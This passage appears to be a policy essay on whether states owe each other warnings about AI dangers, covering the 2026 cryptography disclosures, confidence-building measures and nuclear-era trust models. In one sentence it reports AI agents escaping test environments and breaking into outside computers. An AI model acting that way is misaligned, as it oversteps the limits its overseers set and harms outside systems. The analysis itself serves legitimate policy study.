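Governments have had few occasions to use the nuclear convention. Japan was in contact with the atomic energy agency from the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for better information. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. In a 2019 paper, Olivier Masson and colleagues traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied being the source. The amounts were too small to endanger anyone elsewhere in Europe, so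 Russia could also argue that the release fell below the convention's threshold for reporting. The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report them voluntarily.

Governments use the health rules much more often. The reporting deadline starts only after a government has assessed an event, which leaves room for delay. On 31 December 2019, a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and online reports alerted WHO staff to the outbreak that became the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, a day late. South Africa followed the rules in November 2021, when it promptly reported the Omicron variant. Within two days, Britain, the United States and several European countries had restricted travel from the region against WHO's advice, giving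 governments a reason to report the next variant more slowly.

Neither treaty sets a penalty for failing to warn. The main deterrent to staying silent is the risk that another country will detect the problem, since fallout and infected people can cross borders. A dangerous capability in an unreleased AI model leaves no such trace abroad, so a warning treaty for AI would depend much more on the honesty of the government that knows about the danger.

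### Whether the rules reach AI

Under these rules, a state's duty depends on what it knew or should have known, what it controlled, whether it could foresee the harm, and how serious the harm would be. A holder state with testing agreements often knows about a model's dangers. Its legal power over the developer usually gives it enough control, at least until the developer publishes the weights.

Foreseeability is harder to establish, because the harm usually depends on somebody else's decision, such as a criminal's choice to misuse a model. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into outside computers, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have done, is more like fumes, which drift without anyone's help. Even when somebody else is at fault, a government isn't excused for staying silent about a specific danger it knows of, since Albania was liable for mines that another party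 may have laid. The other party's wrongdoing is a better defence for a government accused of failing to foresee every misuse of a general-purpose system.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". They probably would not cover a model that writes persuasive propaganda, but a model that could shut down hospitals would meet any threshold of seriousness.

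The doubt about private developers confuses attribution with due diligence. A company's conduct is attributed to the state only in special cases, for instance if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, and a voluntary testing agreement falls well short of that. Due diligence concerns the state's own failure to regulate or to warn, which is why Canada could be responsible for the smelter's pollution without owning the smelter.

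The doubt about software is more serious. In 2021 the US government told the United Nations that it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence is a general legal obligation. Britain said much the same about a specific rule for cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands accept such a duty, as did the African Union in 2024. It is less clear what China thinks it owes under existing rules. In November 2026 its foreign ministry responded to British accusations about hacking by calling AI's cyber risks a common challenge that needs new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

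Legal scholars had the same argument over ordinary hacking. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of international lawyers accepted that a state must act against a harmful cyber operation it knows about on its territory, but most of them rejected a duty to take general preventive measures. Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts warned the same year that a broad duty could make conflict more likely, since victims could justify retaliating against a state that never attacked them by saying it had failed to act diligently. Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argued in 2021 that no new cyber rule is needed, because older duties, including the one from the Corfu Channel case, already overlap enough to protect other states.

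The sceptics are more convincing when they argue against a broad duty to prevent misuse than against a narrow duty to warn. If officials knew that a hidden program was about to disable a hospital abroad, it would be odd for the law to let them keep quiet just because the danger was software rather than a mine.

### Weak cryptography and the American warning

In late 2026 the US government faced a less clear-cut case. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and banks, hospitals and governments around the world rely on the same few methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American developers had been telling officials since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The developers had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with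 enough computing power.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of this in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

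The public warning had come three days earlier. The NSA, the American agency that breaks codes and protects sensitive government networks, announced with two other US offices that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". It separately urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that this advice was for the owners, operators and vendors of America's most sensitive classified and military networks. The NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected.

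Other governments followed quickly. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, issued its own advice the same day and cited the American notice, which suggests that the British government knew about the notice in advance. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian officials also called for a faster switch. German officials did the same, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026).

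It is unclear whether Washington owed a warning to these states, or to the many others that use the same cryptography. It knew of the weaknesses, and a practical attack would do serious harm. That harm was foreseeable, since the NSA believes that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. But the mines in the Corfu Channel case lay in Albania's waters, whereas these weaknesses are in mathematics that everyone uses and, as the companies point out, have always existed. The US government controlled only the information and, through its laws, the companies whose models could turn it into an attack. That control supports a duty to stop the models from helping attackers, but it supports a duty to warn only if "elementary considerations of humanity" are enough without a link to territory, which remains unsettled.

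States' behavior also counts against a legal duty. Intelligence agencies have long kept security flaws secret in order to exploit them, and the United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and have restricted what anyone may tell foreigners about them. Governments that thought they owed each other warnings would not normally behave like this. The closest thing to an agreed rule is a voluntary norm that experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, accepted at the United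 Nations in 2015. Under it, states should encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share the available remedies.

The United States therefore probably had no enforceable duty to warn. The best legal case is for a modest duty to tell everyone who depends on the old methods to replace them sooner. The notice of 2 December roughly did this, although it was written for Americans. The US standards agency had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so the remedy was public too.

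A fuller warning could have done harm, and a rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps to show when. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the years a country needs to replace its cryptography, and *z* the years until an attacker can break its current cryptography. If *x* + *y* > *z*, an attacker who records the country's messages during the changeover will be able to read some of them while they still need to be secret.

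Suppose *y* is 5 and *z* is 10. Medical records that must stay secret for 20 years are already exposed, and each month of delay in starting the replacement exposes another month of records. Payment details that matter for only one year are safe, and would still be safe if the warning came three years late. But only a small group knows *z*, and the discoveries may have shortened it.

A good warning gets people to replace vulnerable systems sooner. A careless one also helps attackers break those systems sooner, so other states benefit only if it speeds up replacement more than it speeds up attacks. Simply advising people to switch is likely to help them much more than it helps attackers. Publishing the attack method would do the opposite, because a capable attacker might use it within weeks while a hospital took years to replace its equipment. This problem largely disappears when a flaw affects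 nothing in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) could describe an earlier set of findings openly in July because they did not affect any production systems.

Naming the affected methods without explaining the attack is the difficult case, because it shows defenders what to fix first but also shows attackers where to look. The agencies chose not to name them, but Soghoian recounts that outside experts were soon drawing inferences from the NSA's guidance, so the secrecy may have protected less than intended.

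Vagueness also caused trouble. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) reports that many people concluded that current encryption was already unsafe, which the agencies had not said, and that the price of bitcoin fell. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts who urged calm saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption, which costs more than a planned replacement and can disable important systems. Poorer states are especially likely to have this problem, since a warning does not give them engineers or new hardware.

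The US government could also have tried to prevent the harm by stopping the research. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause it, but the NSA has disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A pause would protect other countries only if nobody else could soon find the same weaknesses. The companies doubt this and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

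Some American intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. That fear is a good reason to withhold the method from Beijing, but not the advice to switch, which Chinese hospitals need as much as American ones. Hostility did not release Albania from its duty to warn a navy it had recently fired on. Private briefings for allies are harder to judge. If Washington told a few friendly governments a month before everyone else, the others lost a month of preparation. By Mosca's arithmetic, that delay matters a good deal for long-lived secrets and very little for most other data, unless an attack is much closer than the agencies have suggested.

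## Confidence-building measures and their record

International law gives states few enforceable duties to warn each other about AI, so most practical proposals rely on voluntary steps by governments. Diplomats have half a century of experience with such steps, mostly for armies, navies and laboratories. Some worked well and others hardly at all, and this record matters for AI because many of the new proposals are adapted from the old measures.

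### What counts as a confidence-building measure

The UN's disarmament office defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust between countries. Puscas starts from this definition in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A treaty to scrap missiles has the same aim, but CBMs do not limit which weapons states own. They change what states tell each other, what they let each other see, or how their forces behave when they meet.

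Arms control requires states to give something up. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Verification means checking whether what a state says is true, and a confidence-building measure (CBM) may or may not include it. Assistance gives another state something it lacks, such as trained staff. Assistance and CBMs overlap, and Puscas counts training for poorer countries as a cooperation measure. This makes some sense, because a state without experts can do little with the information that others share.

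Governments can usually choose whether to join a confidence-building measure (CBM), but once they join, the other participants expect them to comply. A few CBMs, including the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, are legally binding.

| Kind | What a state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tells others about its forces, spending or rules | The UN register of arms imports and exports, since 1991 |
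| Communication | Keeps a line open for questions and explanations | The hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 |
| Observation | Lets others watch or inspect its activities | Inspections of military exercises in Europe, since 1986 |
| Restraint | Limits an activity but not the weapons themselves | The Chinese-Indian ban on firing near their disputed border, 1996 |

The Chinese-Indian ban shows how hard it is to decide whether a CBM has worked. In June 2020 soldiers from the two countries fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones, and at least 24 of them died. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre conclude that the border agreements failed to prevent that year's fighting but probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides mostly avoided using firearms.

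### Troops, ships and laboratories

In the 1970s European governments feared a surprise attack disguised as an exercise. At Helsinki in 1975, 35 states agreed to announce manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance. Inviting foreign observers was optional, and no state had the right to check another's announcements. In 1981 the Soviet Union gave notice of a very large exercise, Zapad-81, without stating how many troops would take part. The United States called this a violation but could do little more.

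The Stockholm Document of 1986 was much stricter. It required 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, which would have been very unlikely a few years earlier. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data about forces and visits to check it. Later versions lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and limited each state to one exercise of more than 40,000 troops every three years.

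The system worked while governments wanted to reassure each other. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part in that year's Zapad exercise, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Germany's defence minister put the true figure at more than 100,000. In February 2022 Ukraine used a Vienna Document procedure to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near its border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded within two weeks. Confidence-building measures cannot stop a government that has decided on war, although Russia's failure to explain its troops was a partial warning.

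The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has a better record. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, sometimes colliding. The agreement required crews to keep their distance, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns at each other. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. American officials counted more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to mid-1983. Better relations in the 1970s may explain some of the early fall, but the count was still lower in 1983, when relations were terrible again.

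The agreement covered how ships behaved, not where they could sail. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there. A similar disagreement may explain why American agreements with China, signed in 1998 and 2014, have achieved less. CNAS notes that air and naval incidents continued despite them. In 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China objects to American military flights near its coast, so it probably intends the intercepts partly to make those flights uncomfortable.

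The Biological Weapons Convention has had the weakest results of these examples. Since 1987 its members have been expected to submit yearly forms, which now cover their high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. Fewer than half did so in a typical year before 2020, and about 100 of 185 did so in 2023. Puscas attributes this partly to a lack of trained staff but mainly to unwillingness. Some states report no major changes although their biotechnology industries have advanced greatly. Others make honest mistakes because their ministries do not coordinate, and a form that contradicts public information can create the suspicion it was meant to remove.

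Critics of CBMs often call them "cheap talk", meaning statements that are easy to make and that nobody can check. The Soviet Union's biological declarations fit this description, because it submitted them while running an enormous secret weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. Puscas accepts in an earlier UNIDIR paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that deception and selective compliance are common problems with CBMs.

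Cheap talk can be useful when both sides would suffer from a misunderstanding. A captain who signals a left turn has no reason to lie, because a lie could cause a collision, and the other captain can see whether the ship turns. The Soviet government, by contrast, gained a great deal from hiding its biological weapons, and a declaration form could not reveal them. The objection that declarations are cheap talk is therefore strongest when a cheat would want to falsify them and outsiders cannot check them. A declaration about an unreleased AI model could easily meet both conditions.

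### Proposals for military AI

Horowitz and Scharre, writing about military AI, worried more about accidents than about an arms race. An army might rush a poorly tested system into service because it believes its rivals are doing the same. A drone might cross a border or open fire when no commander wanted it to, and the other side would not know whether anyone had ordered it.

The most promising idea in the CNAS paper is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. If two navies send uncrewed boats into disputed waters, neither will show the other its software, but each can see how close the other's boats come and whether they fire. The navies could agree on rules for those actions and on lights or radio signals to show that a boat is operating autonomously. They could also notify each other of deployments in disputed areas and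 keep a line open for questions.

A country could even begin alone, by announcing that its boats will never fire first but will fire back. If every navy adopted that rule, no boat would start a fight, as long as the software recognised attacks correctly. Horowitz and Scharre compare such an announcement to saying that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same.

Rules for naval conduct last only if following them does not put a navy at a serious disadvantage. Under the old law of naval warfare, a warship had to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship. Submarines in the First World War could not easily comply because surfacing made them vulnerable, and the restrictions collapsed. Rules requiring markings on autonomous boats have a similar weakness, since a navy that gains from disguise will use it.

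The paper also proposes measures that outsiders could not verify. Nuclear powers could promise that a human will always decide whether to launch, which would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. A government that fears such an attack might want a dead hand, and might be more willing to strike first without one. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating on this promise would do relatively little damage, because most states would sign only if they already planned to keep humans in charge. If they are right, the promise would barely change how launches work, but it could still reassure other states, and officials who want to keep automation out of nuclear forces could cite it in arguments at home.

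Sharing methods for testing AI weapons poses a harder problem, because better tests reduce accidents but also make a rival's weapons work better. CNAS leaves governments to weigh the two dangers and suggests that they share general procedures but keep technical details secret. Most commanders would want an enemy's drones to fail during a war, but in peacetime a reliable enemy drone may well be the lesser danger, because an accident could start a war that nobody wanted.

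### From weapons to general-purpose models

In 2023 OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop that applied the idea to foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the measures that the participants chose:

- crisis hotlines
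- sharing information about incidents
- published descriptions of models, called model cards, system cards or transparency reports
- watermarks and other records of where content came from
- joint red-teaming, in which people from several organisations try to make a model misbehave
- table-top exercises, in which officials and experts talk through an imaginary crisis
- sharing datasets and evaluations

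Companies could carry out most of these measures without waiting for their governments, because the people who can describe an AI model, mark its output or share its test results mostly work for developers. This was a change from measures involving navies, which belong to states.

A system card describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found when they tried to misuse it. Developers can publish one without giving anyone access to the model, which is its main advantage but also makes it hard for outsiders to check. Checking is harder still if the card describes an early version and the public can use only a later one with more safeguards. Shoker and colleagues warn that rival states might exaggerate or hide what their models can do. American testers could check Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 because its weights were public, but Chinese officials cannot check Anthropic's descriptions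 of Claude as freely.

Watermarks are hidden patterns in text, pictures or sound that identify the AI system that made them. In a crisis, they could help expose fakes like the March 2022 video that showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. But rewording can remove a watermark from text, and ordinary image compression can remove some watermarks from pictures. A forger can also add a watermark to a genuine recording to make it look fake, and an intelligence agency would not mark its own forgeries. A more practical suggestion is for governments to mark their real messages, so that a video without the mark deserves suspicion. A single government can start doing this immediately, without trusting the other side.

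Developers can, for instance, share datasets of dangerous requests that their models should refuse. A small company could then test its safeguards without hiring its own weapons experts. American export law restricts some of this information, so many developers test only with material the law does not control. The datasets also cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Shoker and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on safety without revealing what makes their models powerful, because safety and capability are separate fields of research. This holds for sharing a list of questions models should refuse to answer, but less so for sharing methods that make a model follow instructions reliably. Customers and armies both want that reliability, so sharing these methods could improve a rival's weapons.

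The participants did not settle who should pay for a shared record of incidents, or what would count as an incident. They also doubted that the offer of data would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty. They warned that diplomats cannot reassure another country about AI systems if they do not know what companies in their own country have built, and that warning still holds. The named authors came from American companies, universities and research groups, except for one from a British institute. None came from China, so the list of proposed measures shows what one side was willing to propose.

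### What governments were willing to accept

UNIDIR put its own list of measures to governments at a closed workshop at the end of May 2024. The delegates came from all of the UN's regional groups. They gave each proposal a score from 1 to 4 for acceptability, meaning whether it was politically feasible, and another for impact, meaning how much good it would do. These are some of the average scores that Puscas reports:

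| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Support exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Bring experts together to prevent misuse | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold regular military talks about situations that might escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on high-risk or unacceptable uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
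| Publish how lawyers review AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international body or forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The most acceptable measure was one that a government can take alone while giving up little. An agreement on unacceptable uses had the highest expected impact but was noticeably less acceptable. Puscas suggests that this is because it would involve a political commitment. Military talks rated well on both acceptability and expected impact, perhaps because they commit participants only to attending.

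Small differences between the scores are weak evidence, because Puscas gives no number of respondents and warns that the results do not represent all UN members. The delegates were also guessing about impact, since hardly anyone had tried these measures for AI. The low score for a new expert group probably reflects tiredness with meetings as much as opposition, because small delegations already struggle to attend everything. One delegate warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Participants raised incident reporting in discussion, but the survey did not offer a channel for it as a separate option.

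UNIDIR divides confidence-building measures into actions that states agree to take and actions they agree to avoid. The first group includes transparency, such as publishing policies, and cooperation, such as naming a contact person. The second group consists of constraints, which states have accepted mostly in bilateral or regional agreements. Delegates' scores fit that history fairly well, since they showed more support for sharing good practice than for accepting a code of conduct.

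In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) looks to the European Union's AI Act for a way to move beyond general principles. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and requires checks, documentation and human oversight for others, such as software that screens job applicants. Romansky argues that military talks could borrow this method by first agreeing which uses are most dangerous and then deciding what each requires. She also regards the years of negotiation over the Act as a confidence-building measure, because they built trust among the governments, companies and experts who took part.

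The advice to start from particular uses is good, and it is consistent with the high impact score for agreeing on unacceptable uses. The comparison with the EU is weaker, because EU members already trust each other far more than the United States and China do, and they have courts and regulators to enforce their agreements. The Act also excludes systems made only for military purposes, because governments did not want the EU to regulate their defence. If close allies would not accept common rules for military AI, rivals are unlikely to find it easier.

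### Why tanks are easier to declare than software

The Vienna Document relies on counting. An inspector can count 250 tanks, a satellite can photograph them, and moving them takes days. None of this is true of AI models. Someone with a 10-gigabit connection can copy a model the size of GLM-5.4 in about ten minutes, without any change visible from outside.

It is also unclear what a state should count. A force with 250 tanks is usually more dangerous than one with 25, but one model can be far more dangerous than a hundred others. Shoker and colleagues observe that efforts to control AI have concentrated on hardware because computing power is easier to measure. They add that hardware controls are not enough to prevent misuse, because algorithms improve and existing models can be trained further. Even if states agreed on a threshold, a developer could stay just below it, as Russia and Belarus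 officially did with 12,700 troops.

A model's abilities also depend on the tools and prompts that people give it, so a declaration that was true when made may be wrong a few months later. Romansky points out that outsiders have trouble judging whether an AI system is present, how advanced it is and what it is for, even when it is inside a physical weapon. The same model can summarise medical records and choose targets, so an inspector who found it on a military server would learn little about how it was used.

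The notice periods in older agreements also suit AI poorly. If the United States promised other countries 42 days' notice of a new model, as states in Europe do for large military exercises, it would have to announce some models at least 12 days before its own 30-day review began.

Romansky still thinks that CBMs can work without verification if they focus on behaviour and communication. The historical record supports this view for CBMs that set rules for how machines behave in public, such as how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship. It also supports it for CBMs that share practical information nobody gains much by falsifying, such as which office to call or which official must approve a new system. There is much less support for relying on unchecked statements about what a secret model can do, which resemble the biological declarations more than the signals between ships.

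### What governments have signed

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Romansky counts 58 signatories, most of them American allies. China and Russia have not joined. The signatories promise, among other things, to test military AI, to train the people who use it, to review its legality and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they keep these promises. Each government decides what is appropriate, so a signatory need not disclose any particular system, test result or accident.

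A February 2023 draft of the declaration also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. Signing the declaration carries some weight, because it gives allies, journalists and a government's own lawyers a standard to hold that government to. Its weakness as a confidence-building measure is that the rivals who most need reassurance have not joined it.

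The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have tried to include everyone. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026) reports that more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's statement in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, had 85 states attending, but only 40 had endorsed the result by the end of that month. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. A later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) has 45 states, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

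Some governments stayed away for reasons that had little to do with AI. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Harjani and Liu also mention a delay of several months, during which the process lost momentum.

The Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) invites its signatories to adopt CBMs "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". They may share their policies, oversight arrangements and methods for legal reviews "where consistent with national security", hold joint seminars, explore visits to each other's research centres and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. A government could endorse all of this without disclosing anything. The text is useful because it gives a willing government a list of measures to choose from,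 and other governments can use the list to make requests.

An expert commission attached to the summits had recommended more, including a permanent dialogue and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu find the omission of the nuclear agreement unsurprising. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state either voted against a UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk or abstained. Yet a year earlier Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed human control of nuclear decisions in a joint statement that was not legally binding. Nuclear powers seem more willing to state this principle themselves than to let other countries impose it on them.

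Harjani and Liu doubted in February that there would be a fourth summit, but by June a news report had identified Nairobi as the host city (Ndege, 2026, *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi*). The two leading powers have meanwhile continued to prefer bilateral talks. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That principle is broader than the one about nuclear weapons and harder to check, because even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

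## When openness between rivals lowers the danger and when it raises it

Rivals are often safer when they know more about each other, and most confidence-building measures are based on this idea. But even an honest disclosure can do harm if a rival learns that it is close enough to win a race, or learns where to attack. A disclosure that the rival cannot check may achieve nothing. Physicists and political scientists studied these problems for nuclear weapons over decades, and much of what they found applies to AI.

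### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped his occupied country in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the Americans and British were building an atomic bomb. He soon urged both governments to discuss its control with their wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, before they finished the bomb. He told President Roosevelt in July 1944 that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". That September, Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret. Bohr tried again in Washington after the war, then made his case publicly in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), which called for an "open world" in which every country could learn about the others' industry, science and military preparations.

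In his letter, Bohr wanted the countries that had pioneered the technology to be the first to propose mutual openness, though people sometimes remember it as a call for the leading power to open its laboratories first. The pioneering countries were in a special position to make the proposal because they had valuable information to offer. He also thought they should hurry, because once other countries had advanced programmes of their own, the same offer would look like an attempt at coercion.

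Bohr expected the offer to do good even if the other side refused it, because refusing would amount to admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause. This is the weakest part of his argument. A government may refuse in order to hide military weaknesses, and openness would have harmed Stalin's government far more than the American one. Bohr knew this. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr did not think an open world would be in character for the Soviet Union and so wanted to consult it very early, while it was still an ally. By 1950 it was too late for that, and North Korea invaded the South sixteen days after Bohr signed his letter.

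Secrecy had not worked well either. Soviet spies had been sending Moscow details of the American bomb since the war, so Washington had lost many of its secrets without earning any trust.

### Harmless states that fear each other

In a security dilemma, states that only want to be safe end up threatening each other. For example, the United States might build a model that is good at finding software flaws so that it can fix those in American hospitals and power stations. China sees that the model could also be used to break into China's hospitals and power stations, so it builds its own, which alarms the United States. Both could stop if each were sure of the other's intentions, but each has reason to prepare for the worst.

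The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that harmless states can escape this trap by proving they are harmless. He defines trust as a state's estimate of the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd finds that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A gesture therefore reassures only if an untrustworthy state would find it too risky to make.

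Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a benign state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is benign too. If it cooperates, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. If it doesn't, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. So it will refuse to cooperate, and so will a benign rival that reasons the same way.

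Kydd's remedy is for the two states to face a minor issue, with payoffs half as large, before the main one. A benign state that cooperates on the minor issue expects to lose 0.2 there. But if the rival also cooperates, they will trust each other on the main issue, and that prospect is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The benign state therefore expects a total of 0.2 from cooperating, compared with 0.1 from holding back. A hostile state expects 0.2 from exploiting the other side at once, but only 0.1 from pretending to be friendly and cheating later. So benign states cooperate on the minor issue and hostile ones don't, which lets each side learn which kind the other is.

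With these payoffs and 20% trust, the first step has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the main issue. If it were worth only 10%, a hostile state would expect a payoff of 0.34 from pretending to be friendly and 0.04 from cheating at once, so its friendliness would not be evidence of good intentions. If it were worth more than 67%, even a benign state would not risk it. At 10% trust, the range is 20% to 25%, so states that badly distrust each other must start smaller and have less room for error.

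Theorists known as offensive realists doubt that governments can find the right size of step. Yoder and Haynes tested the question by having people play the game in a laboratory. Benign players recognised each other best when the first step was of middling size, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much weaker than in theory. Many benign pairs still ended up competing, especially when they began with little trust. Foreign ministries may behave differently from laboratory volunteers, but they seem unlikely to find it easier to change their minds about an enemy.

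Kydd later used the theory to explain the end of the cold war. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would hardly have done that. Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov had meanwhile begun to open Soviet nuclear-weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, outlined this history for the Open World Conference (2025), a meeting about Bohr's letter. The first big moves towards Bohr's open world thus came from the weaker and more closed superpower.

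A published list of AI safety principles is a very small first step in Kydd's sense, because a government that planned to break them could publish the same list. A rival would learn more if foreigners could inspect a large data centre, since a government with a secret project there would risk exposure. Demonstrations of ability, such as showing off a model's hacking skills, are ambiguous. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) contrasts states that want to show that their goals are compatible with states that exaggerate to win concessions, and a government giving such a demonstration might be doing either.

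### A race with the rival in view

Kydd's states are unsure of each other's intentions, but knowledge about capabilities can be dangerous even when intentions are clear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI does not work properly, the result is a disaster for everyone.

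A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Now suppose that two states are racing and know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *D* and chooses a safety level *s*. The laggard can choose between two courses:

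- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*.

The laggard lets the leader win if *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so when *e* is greater than *D* it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, and the probability of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, explaining only that at this point the laggard would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk.

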